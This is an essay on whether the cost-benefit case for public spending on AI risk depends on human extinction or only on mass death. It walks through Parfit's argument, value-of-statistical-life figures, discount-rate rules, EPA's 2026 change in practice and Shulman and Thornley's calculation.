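# Whether the policy case for reducing AI risk needs extinction rather than mass death

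## Mass death, extinction and the two losses they cause

A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) could kill people alive today, perhaps billions of them. It could also end humanity, which would prevent future generations from existing. One prominent argument for acting on AI risk rests on the loss of those generations. In a smaller literature since the 2000s, economists and philosophers have argued that the deaths alone would justify far more public spending, by the methods governments already use to decide whether a road barrier or a clean-air rule is worth its cost.

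Suppose a finance ministry cares only about people now living. It sets a safety budget after its advisers report that the worst outcome from advanced AI would kill everyone. The advisers then correct themselves and say the worst outcome would kill 90 per cent of humanity. The ministry might cut the budget a little, since a tenth fewer people would die, but it has no reason to cut deeply. A ministry that also cared about thousands of later generations might cut a great deal, because survivors could rebuild. Finance ministries have begun to take an interest in the subject. In May 2026 Andrew Leigh, a minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, gave economists a lecture titled *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026).

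Advocates of spending to reduce AI risk have more to prove if their case depends on extinction. Because people live in widely scattered places and very different circumstances, an argument that AI could cause extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. An argument based on mass death can leave out most of that explanation.

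### The outcomes and the moral views

*Extinction* means the death of every human being. *Mass death* means a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors. The Black Death, which killed about one in three Europeans, was mass death on the scale of a continent. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses the term *global catastrophe* for any event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not anyone survives.

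An *existential catastrophe* permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. A collapse that left a few million people farming with no prospect of rebuilding would count, but a war that killed billions would not if humanity recovered, even after many millennia. Risk estimates for the same hazard can therefore differ widely. Shulman and Thornley report that the philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years, but the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5 per cent. An estimate of deaths should start from the 5 per cent figure.

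*Disempowerment* is a lasting loss of human control over the future, and it may involve few deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a permanent form in which people live on, possibly in prosperity, but have no meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. A death count captures this outcome poorly, and surveys often combine it with extinction. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent probability to AI causing either extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Because that figure covers both outcomes, a ministry cannot calculate expected deaths from it.

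How bad each outcome is depends on whose lives count. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a couple who could have another child. The child's life would be well worth living, and on balance its birth would make nobody else worse off. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, which here means someone already alive, so the couple do nothing regrettable by not having the child. An *impersonal view* also counts people whose existence depends on our choices, so the extra life can make the outcome better.

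Parfit thought person-affecting views inadequate because they cannot explain why a policy of depleting resources seems bad. Such a policy changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the worse-off people of later centuries would not have existed without it and cannot complain that it harmed them. Parfit admitted that he had not found a principle that would explain why the policy seems bad without producing absurd results in other cases.

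*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future deserve great, perhaps decisive, weight in decisions today. A longtermist might pay for a sealed refuge from which a small group could rebuild civilisation, even though it would save almost nobody now alive. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) defends the decisive version, arguing that far-future effects matter most when a society decides how to spend money that could go to any cause.

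### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of his book, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors, but he held that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

Parfit's reason was the length of time at stake. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so the surviving 1 per cent could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live. He expected classical utilitarians to agree because extinction would prevent future happiness. He also expected agreement from people who give little weight to total happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements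 of these kinds probably lie ahead.

Philosophers and economists dispute the size of the gap between the two wars on several grounds. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) note in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that the ranking reverses if only people alive at the time count. With a world population of 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and extinction would kill 80 million more, a ratio of 99 to 1. Some philosophers go further and deny that extinction would be very bad. Greaves and Tarsney list several of them in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, though they themselves assume that it would be.

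Someone who counts every generation equally still needs to know whether the survivors would rebuild the population. Alexandrie and Eden show that the standard argument depends on this recovery, and that standard population models make different predictions about it. In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors with abundant land multiply until the population returns to its old size. In the Barro-Becker model, the one economists mostly use to study how wages and wealth affect family size, the population may not recover. If a disaster destroys people and capital in the same proportion, and output scales with both, each survivor faces the same wages and wealth as before. Survivors then have no new economic reason to raise more children, so the population stays smaller by that proportion permanently.

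In Parfit's example, this means that if the first war destroyed 99 per cent of the capital along with 99 per cent of the people, it would also remove 99 per cent of everyone who would have lived later, and the ratio would return to 99 to 1 even with all generations counted. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a fertility model, because the forces that shape family size would have to stay the same for as long as humanity lasts. Still, Parfit's comparison takes recovery for granted, which is an empirical assumption.

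The length of the future is uncertain too. A billion years is ten million centuries, but if humanity ran a one-in-six risk of extinction in every century, it could expect to survive only about five more. One in six is the risk for the coming century that the Australian Treasury lecture takes from Ord. With some 10 billion people in each of those centuries, the gap between the two wars would be around six times the gap between peace and war, measured in number of people. Parfit's ranking would still hold, but extinction would no longer far outweigh every other consideration.

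### An accounting identity

A simple piece of bookkeeping separates the disputes about the future from the count of deaths:

**Value of a measure = (fall in expected deaths × value per life) + (fall in extinction probability × value of the future)**

In symbols, *V* = Δ*D* × *v* + Δ*p* × *F*. Expected deaths, *D*, are the sum, over all possible catastrophes, of each one's probability times the number of people now alive whom it would kill. The value per life, *v*, is the sum of money that governments call the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death. The probability of extinction is *p*. The value of the future, *F*, is the value a government places on the lives and achievements that extinction would prevent. It excludes the deaths of people now alive because *D* already includes them.

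*F* can take almost any value. On a strict person-affecting view it is zero. For those who count later people, it depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down future benefits. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), noted that a benefit of $1 a year for ever has a present value of $1/*r*, where *r* is the discount rate. At 4 per cent that is $25, as if we counted the next 25 years in full and ignored everything after; at 1 per cent the horizon is 100 years. At 5 per cent, in an example from the Australian Treasury lecture, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now. With no discounting, *F* may be far larger than everything else in the sum.

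A government could also assign *F* a value without settling any of the philosophy, by using what living people would pay for human civilisation to survive. Posner observed that most people care somewhat about whether it survives in future centuries, and the government could count that preference like any other.

In this example, a measure lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points in a world of 8 billion people, and only the catastrophe's lethality varies.

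| Share of humanity killed | Expected deaths averted | Fall in extinction probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7,200,000 | none |
| 99% | 7,920,000 | none |
| 99.99% | 7,999,200 | none |
| 100% | 8,000,000 | 0.1 percentage points |

Expected deaths rise linearly with the share of people killed, all the way to extinction. Going from 99.99 per cent to everyone adds 800 expected deaths, the same as any other increase of 0.01 percentage points. Only the right-hand column jumps at extinction, and *F* determines the size of that jump.

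For the ministry that cares only about the living, the advisers' correction therefore cuts the benefit of each measure by a tenth, whatever value per life the ministry uses. A measure still passes if its benefits exceeded its costs by more than about 11 per cent before the correction. The difference may be less than a tenth, because the identity leaves out hunger, grief and economic ruin, which Posner had in mind when he warned that the death of a third of Americans would have many further bad consequences. Only survivors bear such losses, so including them makes mass death look worse relative to extinction.

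The straight line depends on using the same *v* for every death, which is harder to defend when one event threatens everybody at once. Disempowerment is a bigger gap, because both terms are zero if nobody dies and humanity continues. Covering it would require a future term that includes every kind of existential catastrophe and a separate term for the loss of control that living people suffer.

The Australian Treasury lecture is consistent with this accounting, although Leigh argues that extinction differs from other disasters in structure as well as in scale. His formula adds up society's wellbeing over time, multiplied by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. When the survival term drops to zero, it removes both the remaining years of people now alive and the lives of people not yet born. But people who die in a catastrophe with survivors also lose all their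 remaining years. The deaths term already counts those years, so extinction adds only *F*.

### How the question arose

Posner's 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* applied cost-benefit analysis to asteroids, particle accelerators, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. *The Big One*, a review by the legal scholar Edward Parson (2007), reports that Posner set super-intelligent machines aside as decades away. Posner's book contains a rough version of the two-term sum. He put the cost of an asteroid strike that kills everyone at $600 trillion. He counted 6 billion deaths, doubled that number to include the future lives that nobody would live, and valued each life at $50,000. In effect he set *F* equal to the value of the whole living population. For a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, he did not double the deaths, but he valued each life at $2 million. He used the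 higher value because this strike was likelier, and he cut the value of life a hundredfold for very improbable risks. The smaller disaster therefore came out five times as costly as extinction. Parson found the hundredfold cut unpersuasive, and the example shows how easily the choice of *v* can outweigh *F*.

A decade later, in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Seth Baum (2015) asked how much practical action depends on persuading people to care about the far future. Baum accepts the far-future argument but doubts that enough other people do. In one study he cites, respondents discounted lives saved a hundred years ahead at 8 per cent a year, so that saving one life now counted as much as saving about 2,200 lives then.

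Shulman and Thornley turned the idea into an explicit calculation for the United States. They write largely for longtermists and urge them to rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. Like Baum, they think many people reject the premise that the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss. They also object that a government acting on this premise would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minute reductions in existential risk, and that voters would not keep such a government in office.

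## How governments put a money value on a risk of death

To run an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a government needs a figure for *v*, the value per life. Most rich countries use the *value of a statistical life* (VSL) or a similar measure. The name is easy to misread. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, stress in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life". It reflects how much money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, which economists can study through choices such as taking a safer job at lower wages or spending extra on a safer car.

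### From a small risk to a statistical life

Take a town of 10,000 people where a road improvement would lower each resident's chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Each resident would pay $1,420 for that. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $14.2 million. Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer:

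**VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $1,420 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.2 million**

The life is "statistical" because nobody can say whose life will be saved, or whether any will be. If the residents' risks are independent, the improvement has about a 37 per cent chance of saving nobody this year and a 26 per cent chance of saving two people or more. The residents are buying a small cut in each person's risk, and economists dispute whether the same price applies when the risk is large or when one event threatens the whole town.

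Economists estimate the $1,420 in two ways, the first of which uses wages. If two jobs were identical except that one killed an extra worker in every 10,000 each year and paid $1,420 more, the extra pay would be the price of the risk. No two jobs are that alike, so researchers collect data on thousands of workers and estimate how pay varies with the fatality rate, holding education, experience, region and industry constant. The estimate can be too high because dangerous work is often dirty and tiring too, and part of the extra pay may compensate for that. It can also be too low, since the people who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs, and they accept less extra pay than everybody else would demand. And if workers misjudge the danger, their wages don't reveal much about what safety is worth to them.

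The second way is to ask people in surveys how much they would pay to reduce a small risk of death. Surveys can cover people who have no job, and risks such as pollution that wages don't reflect. Their main weakness is that people often won't pay roughly twice as much for twice the reduction in a small risk, though they should. Suppose respondents would pay $100 to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000 but only $120 to remove a risk of 2 in 10,000. The same people's answers would then imply a VSL of $1 million in the first case and $600,000 in the second.

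Hubbell and Krupnick cite a 2025 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that compared 277 studies from 49 countries. Governments have to choose among many estimates, and they have chosen differently.

### Current official values

The town's $14.2 million is the figure the US Department of Transportation (DOT) sets in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and DOT has raised it every year since for inflation and for growth in real incomes, reasoning that richer people will pay more for safety. DOT applies one figure to everybody, although a rich traveller would presumably pay more than a poor one.

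Other American agencies use similar values. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long recommended $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which is nearly $12 million today after adjusting for inflation alone. The Department of Health and Human Services has used a central value of about $13 million in 2023 dollars, and has its analysts test their results with values from about $6 million to about $20 million, a range that fairly reflects how uncertain the number is.

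The UK's counterpart to the VSL, the *value of a prevented fatality*, is a little over £2 million. At recent exchange rates the American figure is four or five times as high, a far bigger gap than differences in income can explain. Much of the gap comes from the evidence each government used, since wage studies tend to give higher values than surveys do. DOT averaged studies of American wages that used an official census of workplace deaths. EPA drew on 26 older studies, five of them surveys. The British value is based on survey research on road safety from the 1990s, and officials have since updated the value for prices and incomes.

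Health economists more often count years of life than deaths. A *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) is one year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. The UK Treasury's appraisal manual, the *Green Book*, values a QALY at £70,000 in 2020–21 prices. If a typical victim loses 40 healthy years, the loss comes to about £2.1 million at the 1.5 per cent annual discount rate the Treasury has used for health. This is close to the value of a prevented fatality.

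The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments to buy, applies a stricter test. For years its usual limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and in December 2025 the government announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000. At £30,000, the same 40 years are worth about £0.9 million. The Treasury's figure reflects what people would pay, while NICE's limit reflects what the money could have achieved for other patients, because the health service has a fixed budget.

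Counting years of life lost instead of deaths makes a large difference for air pollution, which mostly kills old people, but a smaller one for a catastrophe that kills people of all ages, since the average victim would lose several decades. Which country's figure is used matters more. Replacing the American figure with the British one would cut the estimated benefit of any measure against mass death by more than three-quarters, even with the same estimates of risk.

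### Discounting a death

Government analysts discount deaths as well as money. If the discount rate is *r*, a death prevented in *t* years has a present value of *v* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. With *v* at $14.2 million:

| Death prevented | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | $11.6 million | $10.6 million | $7.2 million |
| In 50 years | $5.3 million | $3.2 million | $480,000 |
| In 100 years | $2.0 million | $740,000 | $16,000 |

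At an annual discount rate of 3 per cent, a life saved in ten years counts as about three-quarters of a life saved today, and at 7 per cent as about half.

Many people find discounting future lives offensive, but it does not have to mean that later people matter less. Suppose a government discounted money but not lives. It could spend $14.2 million to save one life this year, or it could invest the money at 3 per cent, have $19.1 million in ten years and, if the cost of saving a life stayed the same, save 1.34 lives. Waiting would look better now and again ten years later, so the government would never save anyone. Discounting lives and money at the same rate removes this reason to keep waiting.

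There is a good argument for discounting future lives at a lower rate than other benefits. If real incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year and the value of a statistical life grows in step, a discount rate of 3 per cent reduces the value of a future life by only about 1.5 per cent a year. Partly for this reason, the UK Treasury has used a rate of 3.5 per cent for most costs and benefits but 1.5 per cent for health. The higher rate assumes that people will be richer later and so get less from an extra pound, which doesn't imply that they will get less from an extra year of life.

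The American rules on discount rates have changed twice in three years. They are set out mainly in Circular A-4, a guidance document from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies report results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate approximates what savers earn on long-term government debt, and the higher one approximates the pre-tax return on private investment, which matters where a regulation displaces investment. The Biden administration replaced the circular in November 2023. According to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the draft proposed a default rate of 1.7 per cent and the final version set it at 2 per cent.

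That version lasted little more than a year. President Trump rescinded it by executive order in January 2025, according to *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*, an article in The Regulatory Review by Lisa Robinson, a Harvard specialist in these analyses. OMB reinstated the 2003 text on 12 February 2025, and its memoranda up to late June 2026 include no replacement, so an agency that writes a regulation in late 2026 should be using discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. Joseph Cordes, an economist who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, still thinks a revision is due, with only "some caveats", in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

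Spending programmes fall under a separate document, Circular A-94, which went through the same reversal. In *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, OMB's director, Vought (2025), revoked the 2023 version and restored the 1992 version, whose standard discount rate is 7 per cent. OMB also publishes lower rates under this circular each year. The 2026 rates are for leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness comparisons, and OMB (2026) states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

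The government would therefore discount the benefits of a rule requiring AI developers to test their systems at both 3 and 7 per cent, and those of a federal safety research programme at 7 per cent. Neither rate greatly weakens a case based on people now alive, because if the danger lies within the next ten years, preventing their deaths keeps at least half its value. At 7 per cent, a benefit a century away keeps about a thousandth of its value, so the same rules leave almost no value for later generations.

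### Whose deaths count

Governments mostly count their own residents. Under the 2003 circular, US agencies focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents, and report any estimates of effects abroad separately. Hay and Xie (2023), in *Circular A-4*, compared that rule with the draft revision, which would have included noncitizens living abroad in some analyses. The final 2023 version also allowed agencies to take a global view, but it was later withdrawn. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. If a catastrophe killed the same share of every country's population, an American analysis under the current 2003 rule would leave about 96 per cent of the deaths out of its main total.

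An agency that did count foreigners would also have to decide whether to value every death equally. Economists who value deaths in poor countries commonly scale the VSL down with income, since poorer people can pay less for safety. If the agency did the same, counting foreigners would raise the number of deaths about 24-fold but the total benefit by much less.

Official analyses include people not yet born, but only in a limited way. When an agency estimates the effects of a pollution rule in 2050, it uses a population forecast that includes many people born after the rule, and estimates how many of them the rule would keep alive. Estimates of the damage from carbon emissions apply the same method over centuries. Where a rule has important effects on later generations, the 2003 circular permits an extra calculation at a discount rate below 3 per cent but above zero. In all these cases, analysts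 treat the future population as given and estimate the policy's effects on those people. They do not add a VSL for each additional birth or subtract one for each birth that a policy prevents.

Extinction does not fit this procedure. An analyst could use the population forecast as the baseline and count everyone in it as lost, or could count nothing for people who are never born because they do not die. These approaches give very different values of *F*, and guidance written for air filters and road barriers does not specify which to use. This problem does not arise for people killed in a mass death, because they are already alive. Most are in a census somewhere, and the residents among them belong in the calculation under any version of the rules.

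### EPA stops pricing clean air

An agency can easily set this method aside, as EPA did in January 2026. For decades EPA had estimated how many early deaths each air-pollution rule would prevent and multiplied that number by the VSL. Most of those deaths came from ozone and from fine particles, which are small enough to reach deep into the lungs. For a 2024 standard on fine particles, EPA projected up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and up to $46 billion in net health benefits in 2032. That is about $10 million per death, which suggests that the VSL supplied much of the total.

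The change came in the economic analysis for a rule on emissions from new gas turbines. EPA (2026) wrote that its earlier practice had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that it would stop putting a money value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it had enough confidence in the modelling. It listed doubts about how death rates respond to small changes in pollution, how to value a death, which discount rate to use, and how fast incomes will grow. It objected in particular to assigning every ton of emissions the same national average benefit, whether the ton is released over a city or a desert. It also argued that as the air gets cleaner, more of the claimed benefit comes from reducing pollution that is already below the legal standard, where it considers the effects less certain.

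EPA still reports emissions in tons and costs in dollars, so one can't be subtracted from the other. For the turbine rule, it estimated net savings of $34 million to $87 million over eight years at a 3 per cent discount rate. It also estimated that emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, would fall by 15 to 296 tons in 2032.

Hubbell and Krupnick answered within weeks. They argue that EPA had never hidden the uncertainty, because its software produces a full range of results as well as a central estimate, and panels from the National Academies and EPA's own science advisers had reviewed the approach repeatedly. Most of the experts whom EPA consulted saw no safe level of fine particles, so reducing them below the legal standard still brings benefits. Costs are also uncertain, because firms often find cheaper ways to comply than regulators expect, yet EPA gave that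 problem a few lines and kept the dollar figures for costs. If an analysis puts no money value on deaths, they say, nobody can weigh them against costs, which biases the result towards rules that are too weak.

Hubbell led the team behind that software, so he is defending methods he helped to build, but the point about costs is hard to answer. EPA's best objection is the one about average benefits per ton, which the rebuttal does not address. But that objection is a reason to model each rule properly or publish a wider range, since even a range of $10 million to $100 million is more informative than no estimate.

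The courts are unlikely to settle the matter. The Clean Air Task Force, the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club have petitioned EPA to reconsider the turbine rule. But Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the duty to compare costs with benefits comes from presidential orders, which courts do not enforce. The Clean Air Act mostly requires EPA to set limits without weighing costs against the value of health. Jeffrey Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, said in an NPR report carried by GBH that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but has no enforceable duty to do so in any particular way.

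Even before 2026, agencies complied inconsistently. Robinson, drawing on OMB's reports to Congress, finds that only about half of major regulations come with estimates of both costs and benefits. The White House has also loosened the requirement to quantify the benefits of deregulation. According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), an October 2025 memo lists benefits that agencies need not quantify, including "increases in the scope of private freedom".

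Government use of the value of a statistical life is therefore a policy choice, and an administration can stop using it where it judges the estimates too uncertain. Estimates of AI risk are much easier to reject on those grounds than estimates for fine particles. Decades of data link fine particles to deaths, whereas nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and the available probabilities come from surveys and individual judgement. An official who did not want to put a value on deaths from AI could reuse EPA's wording almost unchanged.

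However, EPA's decision covers only two pollutants and did not change what people will pay for safety. DOT still values preventing a road death at $14.2 million in its current guidance, which took effect on 20 March 2026, two months after the turbine rule. Advocates of spending on AI risk can argue that the government should use that figure to be consistent, but they cannot count on a rule that forces an agency to do so.

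## A cost-benefit test that counts only people alive today

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied the cost-benefit method used for road barriers to the risk of global catastrophe, and asked what a small cut in that risk would be worth to the United States. Their arithmetic is short enough for anyone to check, but neither is a neutral party. Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and Thornley wrote the piece at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, a centre of research on longtermism.

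They begin with a package of measures against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They project that funding it for ten years would cost the US government less than $400 billion, and they judge that it would lower the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then convert that reduction into dollars.

### The calculation line by line

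They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if the danger falls equally on everyone, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9. Lowering the probability of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. That is 1 in 1,800 over the decade, or roughly 1 in 18,000 a year, which is close to the size of the risks economists use to estimate the VSL.

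The reduction would save an expected 181,500 lives among 330 million Americans. The package would very probably prevent no catastrophe, but it has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving more than 180 million Americans at once.

Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The department's main figure was $11.8 million. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays all the costs on the first day and gets the whole reduction in risk at the end of the tenth year. Discounting at 7 per cent reduces the benefit to $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. This timing assumption is harsh, because if costs and benefits arrived at the same pace, discounting would shrink both equally and the ratio would be 3.2.

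Some of that $646 billion is the value of saving children born during the decade. Using population forecasts and life tables, Shulman and Thornley calculate that Americans already alive in 2025 would receive about 80 per cent of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Their share is about $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. This estimate is cautious too, because the $646 billion is based on the number of deaths, and children under ten would make up only about a tenth of the American victims. They account for a larger share of the years of life saved because each would lose more years than an adult.

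Both authors think the true reduction in risk is closer to 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, the $11.8 million VSL and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefit is about $8 trillion and the benefit-cost ratio exceeds 20. The table compares this with the cautious version, and with the same version using the department's current VSL of $14.2 million.

| | Cautious version | Less cautious version | Cautious version, current VSL |
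|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Expected American lives saved | 181,500 | about 917,000 | 181,500 |
| Value per life | $7 million | $11.8 million | $14.2 million |
| Discount rate | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| Discounted benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion | $1.31 trillion |
| Benefit to Americans already alive | $517 billion | $6.4 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
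| Benefit to those alive ÷ $400 billion | 1.3 | 16 | 2.6 |

The last column compares a central VSL with a low one, so part of the improvement comes from dropping a safety margin. If the department's range had risen in proportion to its central figure, the low end would now be about $8.4 million and the benefit would be $777 billion. Prices have risen since Shulman and Thornley added up the costs, but the items they list total only $319.6 billion, so the $400 billion figure leaves room for inflation.

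The choice of VSL can change whether a measure passes. Shulman and Thornley say that a hypothetical $1 trillion measure that also cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their conservative numbers, but it passes at $14.2 million per life. The original package needs a VSL of at least $4.3 million to cover its $400 billion cost. The British value, roughly $3 million, would give a benefit of about $280 billion for the same number of lives, so a British official would reject the package unless it cut the risk by more than 0.1 points.

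Shulman and Thornley also check their result by counting years of life instead of deaths. Preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill every American would save about 14.6 billion American life-years, or 44 per person. At $100,000 per QALY, and with the same 5/9, 0.1 points and 7 per cent, the benefit is $412 billion, so the package only just passes. Counting only people already alive would reduce the benefit to about $330 billion, which covers the itemised costs but not the $400 billion ceiling.

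American analysts have often used a lower threshold of $50,000 per QALY, which would halve these benefits and make the package as a whole fail the test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the mid-1990s, that nobody has updated it for inflation or growth, and that it never had a principled basis. Their reply is fair, and they claim only that many individual measures would pass the stricter test. Still, the QALY check supports a much weaker conclusion than the ratio of 20 does.

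### What total extinction would change

The calculation counts deaths and adds nothing for extinction itself. The fraction 5/9 represents 5 billion deaths among 9 billion people, which leaves 4 billion survivors. If the catastrophe killed everybody, the fraction would be 1, and the benefit would rise by a factor of 9/5, from $646 billion to about $1.16 trillion. The whole increase comes from additional deaths among people alive when the catastrophe strikes. Shulman and Thornley set the value of the future, *F* in the first section's accounting identity, at zero, and the package still passes the cost-benefit test.

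They could have defined a catastrophe by a lower death toll. With a $7 million VSL, the benefit equals $400 billion when the event kills 34 per cent of humanity, or about 3.1 billion people. With the current VSL, 17 per cent is enough, or about 1.5 billion. The claim that some people would always survive an AI disaster therefore does not refute the argument. An opponent would have to show that the death toll would be far smaller, or that the spending would not make such an event any less likely.

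### AI on its own

Pandemic measures make up about 94 per cent of the package's itemised total, and AI measures about 3 per cent. Shulman and Thornley take $88.2 billion over five years from the Biden administration's 2023 budget request for biodefence and assume the same amount for the next five years. They add $122.4 billion for a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network that would monitor rivers and sewage for the genetic traces of new pathogens, and $0.8 billion for the body that implements the Biological Weapons Convention. They also include up to $10 billion for measures against nuclear war and up to another $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

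The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual probability of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so a 0.2-point reduction would remove a fifth of the risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider easy to achieve. The Australian Treasury lecture cites Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), who similarly concluded that efforts against extreme biological risks can compete with ordinary health spending even after steep discounting.

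AI has no such record of past disasters, and a package that pandemic spending alone can justify gives no evidence that the AI portion is worthwhile. A proper analysis would test each part separately anyway, so the $10 billion for AI has to pass on its own.

It works out at about $30 per American. At a VSL of $14.2 million, discounted for ten years at 7 per cent, preventing one death is worth $7.2 million today. Thirty dollars is then a fair price for lowering a person's risk of death by about 1 in 240,000. Since a catastrophe kills 5/9 of people, the spending has to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by somewhat more:

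**Break-even reduction = $10 billion ÷ (330 million × 5/9 × $7.2 million) ≈ 0.0000076, or about 1 in 130,000**

Giving only Americans already alive their 80 per cent share raises the required risk reduction to about 1 in 106,000. Also returning to the $7 million VSL raises it to about 1 in 52,000. These reductions are tiny, but how demanding they are depends on the size of the initial risk.

| Probability of an AI catastrophe this decade | Part of that risk the $10 billion must remove |
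|---|---|
| 10% | 1 part in 13,000 |
| 1% | 1 part in 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 1 part in 130 |
| 0.01% | 1 part in 13 |
| 0.001% | three-quarters |

Somebody who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should still approve the spending if it would remove even one per cent of that risk. At 1 in 100,000, the spending would have to remove most of the risk, and few programmes manage that. Benefits to people alive today can therefore justify the spending even for someone quite sceptical about AI risk, but not for someone who thinks the risk is practically nil.

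### A reduction that nobody has measured

Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds that match everything we know about ours. Where we are unsure, the worlds vary in proportion to the evidence for each possibility. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. They call this a low bar and concede that a full defence would need more space than a chapter allows.

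Whether the bar is low depends on the total risk, which Shulman and Thornley calculate from Toby Ord's estimates. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the combined risk is about 17 per cent a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade if spread evenly. An American alive today would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one of these catastrophes by the mid-2030s. Shulman and Thornley call that about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, though the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite make it closer to eight. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the total risk, which seems believable for $400 billion. Their preferred cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from laboratory inspections,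 sewage monitoring, arms-control diplomacy and $10 billion of AI research.

Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is the risk of any existential catastrophe, including disempowerment, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people. If half of Ord's AI scenarios left most people alive, the risk of mass death from AI would be about 0.5 per cent a decade instead of 1 per cent. The spending would then have to remove about 1 part in 700 of that risk, which is still a small share. Shulman and Thornley point out that using Ord's figure for pandemics in this way understates the risk of mass death, because a disease could kill 5 billion people without ending humanity's prospects.

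They say their estimates need not be accurate so long as the risks exceed some low value. This defence is much stronger for the AI spending than for the whole package. In the cautious version, the package fails the test if it reduces the risk by less than 0.062 percentage points, or 0.077 if only Americans already alive count. The current VSL lowers those thresholds to about 0.031 and 0.038, but a guess of 0.1 could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If the AI spending were only as effective per dollar as the package on average, it would still reduce the risk by about 1 in 32,000, four times the reduction it needs to pass.

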